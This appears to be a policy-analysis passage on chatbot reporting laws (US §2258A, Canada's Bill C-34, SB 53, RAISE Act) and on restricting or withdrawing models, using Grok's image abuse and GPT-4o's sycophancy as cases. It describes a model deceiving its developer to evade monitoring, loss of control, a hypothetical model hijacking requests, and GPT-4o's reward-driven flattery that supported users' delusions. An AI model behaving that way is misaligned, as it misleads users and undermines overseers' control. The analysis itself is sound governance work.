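A law about dangerous users can require a company to look for danger, or only to report danger it has already found. Only a duty to look affects everyone's conversations, because reports cover just the few that somebody has found worrying. US law on child sexual abuse material has required only reports since the 1990s. Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, mixes the two approaches. California and New York have written a different kind of reporting law, which covers dangers from the models themselves.

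### The American rule on child abuse material

The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), usually known as section 2258A, requires online providers to report apparent crimes involding child sexual abuse material. Once a provider has "actual knowledge" of the facts, it must report them as soon as it reasonably can to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes cases to the police. If the facts suggest only that someone is planning such a crime, the provider may report it but doesn't have to.

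A large service that knowingly fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first offence and $1 million for later ones, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*. But no provider has to monitor, scan or search its users' content, and one that should have known about illegal images but didn't does not violate §2258A. A manufacturer, by contrast, can be liable under section 10 of the *Restatement* for missing a risk it should have known about.

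Congress has a good constitutional reason to stop there. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. If a company searches its own servers for its own reasons and gives the police what it finds, prosecutors can generally use the evidence. But if the government makes the company search, the company may become the government's agent, and the search may then need a warrant. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), a case about drug and alcohol tests that railroads gave their workers under federal rules. The Court treated even the tests that the rules allowed but did not require as government searches, because the government had strongly encouraged them.

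Defendants have made the same argument about internet companies. In *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), a man whose images AOL had detected claimed that the reporting law had made the company a government agent. A federal appeals court disagreed, because the law required AOL to report what it found but did not require it to scan. If Congress had required the scanning, Stevenson would have had a much stronger case, and a court might have excluded the evidence against him. A law that required every provider to scan could therefore make some offenders harder to convict.

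This problem doesn't necessarily make a duty to search unconstitutional. In *Skinner* the Court upheld the tests without warrants because they served railway safety rather than ordinary criminal investigation. A legislature could similarly argue that its searches serve to prevent mass shootings. But searching millions of people's private conversations and sending the results to the police is much harder to justify than testing a train crew after a crash.

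Under the American approach, a company can avoid the duty to report by not looking for illegal material. In 2023 Apple made 267 reports to the tip line and Facebook made more than 17 million, yet both could have complied fully with Section 2258A. The services are very different, so the gap doesn't measure how hard each company tried, but Apple's customers almost certainly had more than 267 illegal files.

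Many providers search anyway, partly because they don't want to host this material and partly because known images are fairly easy to find. Software computes a short code, called a hash, from each picture and compares it with the hashes of pictures investigators have already identified. A match is strong evidence, and the picture is illegal almost regardless of why the person has it.

Section 2258A works as well as it does because the file a company reports is often both the crime and the evidence of it. Threats of violence are different, because a reviewer can have actual knowledge that a user typed certain words without knowing whether the user means them. If a law copied 2258A and required reports of "known" threats, companies would be left to argue about what they knew and would have a reason to employ fewer reviewers.

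It's also unclear how far 2258A applies to chatbots. Its definition of a provider comes from federal electronic communications privacy laws. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that one of those laws, the Stored Communications Act, applies to ChatGPT. If other courts go further and decide that chatbots fall outside the definitions, Congress may have to add chatbots to 2258A by name.

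### What Bill C-34 would require of a chatbot

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. Most of the bill concerns social media, but according to *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Osler, it would also be among the first Canadian statutes to place safety duties directly on chatbot operators.

The first-reading text of *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) defines a chatbot service as a conversational AI system that the public can reach through a website or an app and that could simulate a lasting human relationship. The bill's duties would apply to services with more users than a threshold set by the cabinet, and to smaller services that the cabinet designates as risky. In *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, the pseudonymous blogger arcanistzed points out that a talking toy might escape the definition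 because a child uses it through neither a website nor an app. A business that reaches a model only through an API might escape it too.

An operator would have to take adequate measures against the risk that its chatbot communicates harmful content. The bill lists seven kinds, including content that incites violence, content that induces a child to self-harm, and terrorist material. The operator would also have to reduce the risk of certain behaviour, such as a chatbot pretending to be a licensed professional, manipulating users into an unhealthy attachment, or encouraging suicide or serious violence. These duties concern what the model does, and a company could largely meet them through training and testing before anyone uses it.

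Under section 51, a chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation if a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. It must direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is open at that moment and lets them talk to a human. The regulator could add further measures for these situations.

The regulator would be a new Digital Safety Commission. Each operator would send the commission a digital safety plan describing the risks the operator had found, its measures against them and how well those measures worked. The plan would also have to cover the operator's criteria, "if any", for notifying the police of possible violence, along with the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances. The operator would publish the plan without those circumstances or any other details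 about notifications that could harm an investigation.

This would provide the number of police referrals, which OpenAI's promise of transparency left vague. It would not show how many referrals turned out to be baseless, or how many worrying accounts the operator reviewed but did not refer. Both figures would help anyone judge whether a threshold is too high or too low.

The maximum administrative penalty is C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, so a company with revenue of C$20 billion could owe C$600 million. A violation that continues for more than one day counts as a separate violation each day. An operator that disobeys the commission's orders, obstructs it or misleads it commits an offence and can be fined up to C$20 million or 5% of revenue. An operator can avoid liability by showing due diligence, meaning that it took reasonable care to prevent the violation.

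### When an operator should notify the police

Section 17 of the bill directs the commission to write guidelines on when an operator "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), what information to include and how to send it. The guidelines must cover content that creates "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The bill does not require operators to notify the police of violent users.

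That wording is much broader than the threshold OpenAI applied in June 2025. It does not require imminent violence, a plan by the user or an identifiable victim. In criminal cases, Canadian courts treat reasonable suspicion as a matter of possibility rather than probability, and here the suspicion need only be of a risk. The risk must be to another person, so the wording does not cover threats to oneself.

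In the invented example of a provider with a billion users, about one in thirteen of the people still flagged after a first human review was dangerous. A one-in-thirteen chance could well count as a reasonable suspicion of a risk. If the commission simply repeated the bill's wording and the provider followed it, the provider might report almost 11,000 people to the police, most of them harmless.

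The phrase in section 17 identifies the cases that the commission's guidelines must cover, but the working trigger for notifying the police doesn't exist yet. The commission has to describe the "circumstances" in which an operator should notify them, and it can improve on that phrase. For example, it could tell operators to have a trained person review the conversation first, or to look for signs of preparation. It must consult the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner and take freedom of expression, equality and privacy into account.

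An operator would not face a penalty merely for ignoring the regulator's published guidelines, because penalties apply to breaches of the act, its regulations and the commission's orders. But a judge deciding whether an operator had been careless would probably want to know why it hadn't followed the guidelines.

The commission might also be able to make notification compulsory. Section 52 lets it issue binding regulations on measures for situations in which a user expresses an intention to seriously hurt someone, and notifying the police could be such a measure. But a company would have a good argument that the commission lacks this power. Section 128 requires the minister to review the act within three years of that section taking effect, and the resulting report must recommend whether to oblige operators to notify the police. That requirement would make little sense if the commission could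 already impose the obligation.

### Whether an operator must look

Under section 12, the act seems not to require operators to search their services proactively for harmful content, although regulations could require them to use technology that stops people uploading child sexual abuse material. Parliament would thus avoid ordering general searches, which would raise constitutional problems in the United States and which European law forbids governments to impose on online hosts.

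But a chatbot can't interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill someone unless software recognizes the statement, so Section 51 requires some form of detection in every conversation. The two provisions are formally compatible, because the definition of "harmful content" doesn't cover a user's account of their own suicidal thoughts. However, a threat to attack someone might count as content that incites violence, and an operator could then reasonably ask which section prevails.

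Section 51 requires fairly limited detection. A chatbot already processes each message to answer it, and it could recognize a crisis and display a helpline without storing the conversation for staff or telling anyone. The company need not link accounts, study a user's history or have a person read anything, so it could comply without ever learning that a particular user was dangerous.

The bill leaves the amount of monitoring largely to the company. Section 12 removes an obligation to search but does not limit voluntary searching. The bill exempts private messages on social media from its duties, but not private conversations with a chatbot. Canadian privacy law would still apply, and the operator would have to keep the records needed to show compliance.

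Section 51 also leaves a gap because it applies when a user "expresses" an intention, and people planning violence can describe it as a story or a hypothetical question. An operator that waited for a plain statement would miss them, but treating every violent story as a confession would interrupt many people who are writing fiction.

### The bill in December 2026

On December 5, 2026, C-34 was still before the House of Commons heritage committee, with one day of public testimony left and amendments to follow in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Marc Miller, the minister responsible, has said he is open to amendments, and the government has the majority to decide which ones pass. Even after the bill becomes law, its provisions will take effect only on dates the cabinet chooses.

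Most of the argument over Bill C-34 has been about its ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and its definition of hate speech. In September, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Mark Carney had promised action that fall, but it was unclear whether he meant C-34 or something new.

The law professor Michael Geist told the committee that the bill leaves 50 key decisions to be made later, 19 by the cabinet and 31 by a commission that doesn't exist yet (*Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist, 2026). *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes a Conservative MP who cited government estimates that the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more before it could act. The guidelines on notifying the police may therefore not appear until 2028. If the review takes all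 the time it is allowed, the recommendation on compulsory reporting could come several years after that.

### Too little reporting or too much

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it lacked a requirement for AI companies to report violent content to the police, which the province had requested after the shooting. In The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026), she said Miller had told her that the government preferred to handle reporting through guidelines.

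Sharma has a point about the worst cases. It is odd to fine a company for failing to display a crisis line but let it set its own policy on calling the police when its trained reviewers believe a user is going to kill people. Parliament could require a report in that narrow situation without requiring anyone to search. Like 2258A, though, such a rule would let a company avoid the duty by having nobody review the flags.

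Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, makes the opposite complaint. In the Epoch Times article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, he argues that unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of revenue will lead companies to keep and monitor more conversations and send false positives to the police. People with innocent questions about crime, terrorism or mental health may then stop asking them. He also notes that the police could receive private conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain.

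The duties are unclear. As arcanistzed observes, the bill lists factors the commission must consider when judging whether a social media company's measures are adequate, including their effectiveness, the size of the service and the company's technical and financial capacity, but it gives no such list for chatbots. Two competent lawyers could give a client quite different advice about the chatbot sections. Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* (2026) cites a related warning from the Canadian Civil Liberties Association that platforms afraid of fines could suppress lawful but controversial speech.

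Neilson is less convincing on how the fines would lead to police reports. He suggests that the crisis services in section 51 might include the RCMP, but under that section companies refer users to a service without giving anyone their names. Since the police guidelines carry no direct penalty, the fines give companies a stronger reason to interrupt conversations than to report people. An unnecessary interruption is a nuisance and could make someone in distress feel rejected, but it doesn't send police to their home.

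Still, some pressure to over-report would remain. An operator would have to describe its notification criteria to a regulator that can fine it for other things, and it would know that its failure to report a future killer could end up in the news. The bill contains no penalty for sending the police a baseless report. Neilson and Sharma could therefore both be right, because companies could report too many doubtful cases and still be free not to report a grave one. A narrow legal duty to report, together with a published count of reports that proved wrong, would address both complaints more fully than guidelines alone.

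The Department of Justice's Charter Statement, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights that the bill engages. A duty to search conversations on behalf of the police would make that privacy issue harder to resolve in Canada too.

### Incidents at frontier developers

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require AI companies to report dangers, but they wouldn't have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge account. Both laws apply to developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models. SB 53 defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

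Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

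A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

New York's legislature passed a bill somewhat different from California's law, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the basis of amendments that brought the two close together. They differ mainly in their reporting arrangements.

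| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, a suitable police or public safety agency | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
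| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |

Whether the developer must report an incident depends on the size of the disaster and the model's part in it, even if a user was involved, for example by asking for a biological weapon. The espionage campaign that Anthropic found in September 2025 probably wouldn't have qualified even if SB 53 had been in force, because people made the important decisions and nobody has reported deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

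These laws come closer to a duty to look than 2258A does. The deadlines start only when the developer discovers or identifies an incident, so a developer could in theory delay them by not investigating. But SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they assess catastrophic risks and identify critical safety incidents, though they choose much of the method themselves. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally.

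Legislators can require this more easily because the developer is mostly examining its own model. Testing whether a model will help make a pathogen or try to disable its monitoring doesn't require anyone to read users' conversations. The privacy objection is therefore much weaker, and the constitutional problem of searching people on the government's behalf doesn't arise.

### A user who hints at violence

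Suppose a 19-year-old called Daniel spends three weeks complaining to a hosted chatbot about the warehouse that fired him. He asks when the shifts change and how long the police usually take to get there. One night he writes that they'll all be sorry on Monday. A classifier flags the account, and a reviewer thinks he may be dangerous but isn't sure.

Section 2258A concerns the sexual abuse of children, so it does not apply here. If Daniel had also uploaded an illegal image and the reviewer had seen it, the company would have to report the image, but this law would not require it to mention the warehouse.

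If C-34 were in force and Daniel lived in Canada, the company would first have to consider section 51. "They'll all be sorry" might express an intention to hurt people, and after the questions about shifts and police response times, a cautious operator would have the chatbot stop and direct him to someone he could talk to. If the company didn't do this, the commission could seek a penalty, and the company could argue that it had taken reasonable care. The reviewer's worries would probably meet the low standard in section 17. The guidelines might then advise the company to notify the RCMP, but it could decline without breaking the act. If the classifier had never flagged Daniel, section 12 would protect the company from a complaint that it should have searched his account for harmful content, but not from questions about why the chatbot continued the conversation.

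SB 53 would not require a report, and neither would the RAISE Act once it takes effect. Even if Daniel killed five people on Monday with the chatbot's advice, the deaths would fall far below the threshold for a catastrophe, and a chatbot answering a user's questions is not a loss of control. A report could be required if the model had given him expert help with a chemical weapon and he had killed 60 people. The company would then have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable agency if more people were in imminent danger.

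As the law stood on December 5, 2026, none of these four measures would have required the company to call anyone before Monday. The company could have closed Daniel's account without telling anyone, and his victims' families would have had to persuade a court that ordinary negligence law required more.

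## Grok's image editing and GPT-4o: restricting and withdrawing a model in use

Closing an account stops one user, but it does little good when the model itself is at fault or when too many people misuse a feature for the provider to ban them fast enough. The provider must then restrict the model for everyone or withdraw it. OpenAI faced this decision in April 2025, when a new version of its GPT-4o model began flattering ChatGPT users. It restored the old version about five days after it started releasing the new one. Elon Musk's company xAI faced the same decision in January 2026, when people were using its chatbot Grok to undress strangers in photographs. xAI's owner took sixteen days to announce a restriction that addressed the actual problem.

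### Five kinds of restriction

Companies had a published guide to such situations. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, adapted the way cybersecurity teams respond to break-ins and applied it to AI models that turn out to be dangerous after release. They sort the available measures into five kinds:

- limits on users, such as blocking a group of people or cutting off everyone except approved customers
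- limits on the rate of use, such as a maximum number of requests per hour
- limits on features, such as filtering the model's output, stopping customers from retraining it, or training a dangerous ability out of it
- limits on kinds of use, such as forbidding high-stakes applications or disconnecting the model from the web
- shutdown, which ranges from taking a model off the market to destroying it

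A developer can combine different kinds of restriction. In one hypothetical example, a company raises its hourly limit on requests, which makes it practical to run autonomous agents for long periods, and some users then deploy agents to destabilize a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services.

O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four stages. In the first, preparation, a developer decides which events should trigger which measures, who can order them, and what customers will use if the model is withdrawn. In the second, it monitors the model and analyses any warning signs. In the third, execution, it contains the damage and then fixes the cause. For example, it might disable the account of someone who is designing a pathogen, then retrain the model so that it won't help the next person. In the last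 stage, recovery, it tests the repaired model, restores service and works out why nobody caught the problem earlier.

O'Brien and colleagues pay particular attention to who can stop a model. They suggest that AI developers consider sharing this authority, as Toyota did when it gave every worker on its production line a cord that could halt the line. In another of their examples, a model starts hijacking other customers' requests in the middle of the night. The chief executive is asleep, so the leader of the security team shuts the model down without asking, as the company's plan allows.

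Developers have since adopted much of this, especially the monitoring. The classifiers, investigators and account bans that OpenAI and Anthropic use against spies and propagandists fit the framework. Since May 2025, Anthropic has also run filters on its most capable models to block help with biological and chemical weapons. Preparation seems to be the weakest part. Companies publish far more about the tests a model must pass before release than about what would make them withdraw it or what their customers would do without it.

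### Grok from December 29 to January 14

Grok is built into X, Musk's social network. SpaceX, his rocket company, now owns both xAI and X. On December 29, 2025, X introduced a feature that let people alter real photographs. The Independent reported that they could use it to remove someone's clothes or put them in a sexual pose. A user could reply to a stranger's photo with a short request, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly underneath.

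Grok's new image-editing feature became popular very quickly. AI Forensics, a European research group, examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from December 25 to January 1, according to Computer Weekly. People in "minimal attire" appeared in 53% of the images, and most of these people looked like women. The sample begins four days before the feature launched, so it doesn't show how much of this the feature caused.

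According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, Musk first responded by laughing at the altered pictures, and he praised the growth in X's users. On January 5, Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, wrote to X to ask what it was doing to protect people. X replied by the January 9 deadline.

That same day, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, xAI limited Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. The limit applied on X, but TechSpot noted that anyone could still make images for free in the separate Grok app, which did not post them publicly. On January 14, X announced a block on using the Grok account to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. DW reported that the block covered paying subscribers too, and that X would also restrict some image generation by location.

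The first measure restricted the feature to paying subscribers without fixing it, so they could still produce the pictures. People may be more careful when their name and credit card are on file, but that works only if the company finds and punishes those who aren't. A spokesman for the British prime minister complained that xAI had turned unlawful image-making into a premium service.

The second measure was at least the right kind, but it didn't work reliably. On January 15, The Washington Times (2026) cited reports that people could still use Grok on X to undress others in images. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that Reuters found Grok kept making sexualized images even when users told it that the people in them had not consented.

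### Three million images, roughly

The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between December 29 and January 8. Using AI to help classify them, it judged 12,995 (65%) to be sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. If the sample was representative, Grok produced about three million sexualized images on X in that period.

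The sample also included 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children, from which the CCDH estimated a total of about 23,300. Because the sample had so few of these images, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if every image was classified correctly. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that there were "at least" 23,000, but the CCDH's figure is a central estimate, so the true number could be lower.

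The New York Times (2026) did its own, more conservative analysis and found that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualized images of women. It counted only images of women and covered nine days instead of eleven, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

Neither figure is a count of victims. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the CCDH didn't examine the original photographs or the users' requests, or try to establish consent. Some adults will have asked for pictures of themselves. But even if nine in ten of the sexualized images were innocent, about 300,000 would remain. So high a proportion seems very unlikely given what people were publicly asking for.

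### What delay means for a duty to intervene

In most of the cases so far, a provider could find harm only by looking through private conversations. Here, the requests and results were both on a public website that Grok's owner controlled. X had heard about the problem by January 5 at the latest, when Ofcom wrote to it. If Grok produced images at a steady rate, which is a simplification, it made about 1.1 million more sexualized images between then and the end of January 8, including about 8,500 of children.

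A duty to intervene wouldn't mean much if the provider could take as long as it liked. How quickly it has to act should depend on how sure it is, how bad the harm is and what other people would lose from the first step. xAI had strong evidence of serious harm. It may have needed a week or more to build a filter that could tell a beach photo from an abusive one, which is fairly difficult. But it could have switched off photo editing on January 5 and brought it back when the filter worked, and users would have lost a week-old feature.

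Turning the feature off would have driven some people, but probably not all, to other websites that make fake nudes. The New York Times found that Grok's output over a few days surpassed collections of sexualized deepfakes from other sites. Much of Grok's appeal must have been that it was free, required no skill and showed the result to the victim and her followers.

SpaceX blames the users. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) quotes a statement in which X's safety team said that people had deliberately got around its safeguards. *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualised 'deepfakes'* (Geo News, 2026) reports that xAI has also sued one of them, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. People who make such images are certainly responsible for them, but xAI's servers generated each one, and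 a lawsuit in July doesn't help someone whose picture Grok altered in January. Many of the requests were also simple enough that anyone testing the feature before its launch could have tried them.

X also had to take down the pictures Grok had already posted. Most AI providers can't do this, but X could because it hosted the pictures itself. The magazine Holyrood reports that 29 of the 101 images of children in the CCDH's sample were still public on January 15. Some that X had removed from posts remained available to anyone with the direct link, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

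Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded the website MuslimGirl.com, says in a lawsuit that Grok made sexualized pictures of her, including some without her hijab. According to Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), she alleges that when she reported the pictures on about January 2, X hid them from her but left them visible to everybody else. She hasn't yet proved this. If it is true, reporting the pictures did more to spare X further complaints from her than to protect her.

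### Eleven months of proceedings

The quickest official responses were temporary bans. Malaysia was among the countries that banned Grok in January, and the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026) records that some of the bans ended after new safety measures.

Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12 and hadn't reached a decision by early December. In October it narrowed the investigation to X's duties concerning illegal content, according to its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). These duties include minimizing how long the most serious illegal material stays up. Ofcom had also found that some users could get past X's age checks for pornography, but it said this had no direct connection with Grok, and X fixed it. If Ofcom thinks X broke the law, it must issue provisional findings and let X respond.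 It can then impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases ask a court to block the site.

The European Commission hasn't finished its investigation either. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, argues that X should have covered Grok in the annual risk reports it must file under European law. X has filed three reports without assessing Grok in any of them. In one, it considered images of child abuse but classed their spread on X as a low risk. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, which may help explain why nobody had a plan ready.

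In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23, 2026. Both states rely on consumer protection law and accuse the companies of misleading people about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful practice. Virginia can seek up to $2,500 for each wilful violation and Oregon up to $25,000, so the total penalties depend heavily on how the courts count violations. The states could also win on the misleading promises alone, without any judge deciding how quickly xAI should have acted.

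### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's problem the previous spring was sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of it. In part of a chatbot's training, the model writes answers, scoring systems rate them, and the training process makes highly rated answers more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks this score and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

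The update's automated tests generally looked good, and so did its A/B tests, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But the company had no launch test for sycophancy, and it gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B tests were a poor check for sycophancy because they relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause it.

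OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Many users complained over the weekend, and VentureBeat (2025) reports that the model was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and this reduced the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company didn't want to break anything else. Altman announced on Tuesday that free users had the old version back and paying users would soon follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

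This response was close to what O'Brien and colleagues had recommended, with a quick measure to contain the damage followed by a proper fix and a public review. It was still too slow to protect anyone whose delusions the model confirmed that weekend. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, so a fault that seriously harmed one in a million could have harmed hundreds.

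The rollback was also about as easy as a withdrawal can be, because OpenAI still had the old version and users had not had time to grow attached to the new one. Earlier withdrawals had also come soon after release. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive posts, and Meta withdrew Galactica, which was built for scientists but made things up, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would hesitate much more to withdraw a model once other products depended on it.

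OpenAI promised to treat bad model behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the metrics looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy and announce even subtle updates. The first promise matters most, because the testers had noticed something off in April but had no way to stop the launch.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which people had been using for more than a year, from the ChatGPT menu. Many users were furious. Some had built their writing or their work around it, and others described losing a friend. Within about a day Altman said that paying subscribers could have it back. He later admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on for their work had been a mistake, and promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o for good.

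On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. But only paying subscribers had been able to choose it since August, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could still be several hundred thousand people. The fifteen days' notice was also shorter than the about three months OpenAI had given software developers before it withdrew a version of the same model from its API.

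Developers need the time because a replacement can break a product even if it is no worse than the old model. Suppose a clinic's software asks a model to summarize each patient's letter in a fixed format. A new model may write better summaries but put the date in a different place, and the software may then file them under the wrong appointment. Everything has to be retested, and a small company may not have the staff to do it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a sudden shutdown could cost lives, so they want AI developers and their customers to agree on a fallback beforehand, such as an older model or a human operator.

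Individual users lose work too. A novelist may have spent months learning which instructions produce the right tone, and most of that knowledge is useless with another model. She still has her old conversations, but she can't continue them with the same model.

Emotional dependence is harder to weigh. Losing GPT-4o may have been a real bereavement for a lonely person who talked to it every evening, and it would be unkind to dismiss that because GPT-4o is software. But the attachment may also have been part of what was wrong with the model. Later in August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. More families sued in November. OpenAI denies responsibility. If a model harms vulnerable people by making them rely on it, they may be among those who protest most when it is withdrawn, so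 a loud protest doesn't show that the withdrawal was a mistake. But it does mean the company should withdraw the model gently, with notice and some help for people in distress.

The lawsuits also make the timing difficult to defend. OpenAI gave low use as its reason for withdrawing GPT-4o. Paying subscribers shouldn't have kept the model for another six months if it was dangerous enough to withdraw for safety reasons, and without such a danger there was no obvious reason to give users only two weeks to leave.

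### Recalling a phone and recalling a model

In September 2016 Samsung recalled the Galaxy Note 7, a phone whose batteries were catching fire. Some of the replacements caught fire as well, and in October Samsung stopped making the phone. By December Americans had returned more than 93% of the phones, and Samsung announced a software update that would stop the rest from charging. The phone network Verizon at first refused to send out the update because some customers might have no other phone to use in an emergency over the holidays, it said.

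OpenAI replaced GPT-4o for all of its hundreds of millions of users in about a day, whereas many owners of faulty cars or phones ignore recall notices. Reaching everyone is a large advantage for safety, but people sometimes have good reasons to ignore a recall, and users of a hosted model can't. A Note 7 owner with no other phone could accept the risk and keep using it for three months, while a ChatGPT user who preferred GPT-4o could not keep a copy.

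The Note 7 recall also involved more people who could object. American regulators supervised it, the mobile networks had to cooperate, and each owner had to hand over the phone, usually for a refund or a different one. A provider of a hosted model can usually withdraw it without anyone's approval. Regulators in some places can order a withdrawal, but American law rarely requires the provider to recall a model. Users accept terms of service that let the company change the product, but few would say they had consented to losing a particular model on a particular day.

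The comparison applies only to the model. Grok's pictures were more like the phones, because once other people had saved them, X couldn't get them all back.

### When to restrict and when to withdraw

A partial restriction is usually better than withdrawing the whole model when the provider can separate the harmful part from the rest and the restriction works. Grok's photo editor easily met the first condition. Stopping Grok from undressing people in photos didn't require taking away the whole chatbot, which people also used to answer questions and write code.

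GPT-4o was harder to restrict because its fault, a flattering manner, affected every conversation. As a partial measure, OpenAI began in September 2025 to switch some emotionally sensitive conversations to a newer model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Subscribers complained that they were paying for one model and getting another. Their complaint was fair, particularly where the switch wasn't obvious, but the measure was a reasonable compromise. It left GPT-4o available for novels and office work and kept it out of some of the conversations where flattery could do the most harm.

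Withdrawal makes more sense when the provider doesn't understand the fault, or when people quickly get around each new restriction. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company whose filters fail because attackers are using a leaked model to find ways past them. Its own model soon gives out a method for making airborne rabies. The company considers keeping its model running for trusted customers, but attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it shuts the model down for everyone until it has a fix.

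Withdrawing a model is also much less disruptive early on, when fewer people depend on it. A company that is unsure about a model in its first week should therefore be readier to pull it than one that is equally unsure after a year. This is a good reason to watch a new model especially closely at first and to keep the old one running for a while.

### Withdrawing a model for convenience

A company has no duty to run a model forever, and may reasonably stop offering an old one that takes up servers and engineers' time. Owners of a discontinued car can keep driving it, but everyone who uses a hosted model loses it when the provider discontinues it. The control a provider needs in an emergency therefore also lets it move customers to a model that is cheaper to run or more expensive to buy. A real safety measure can also be good for sales, as when xAI responded to abuse of its image tool by charging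 for access.

O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to write these measures into their contracts, so that customers can't object when a model suddenly disappears. They also want exceptions to any promise that the service will always be available, because a company facing penalties for every hour offline might restore a dangerous model too soon. Both are sensible, but a clause broad enough to cover every emergency could also let a company withdraw a model because of poor financial results.

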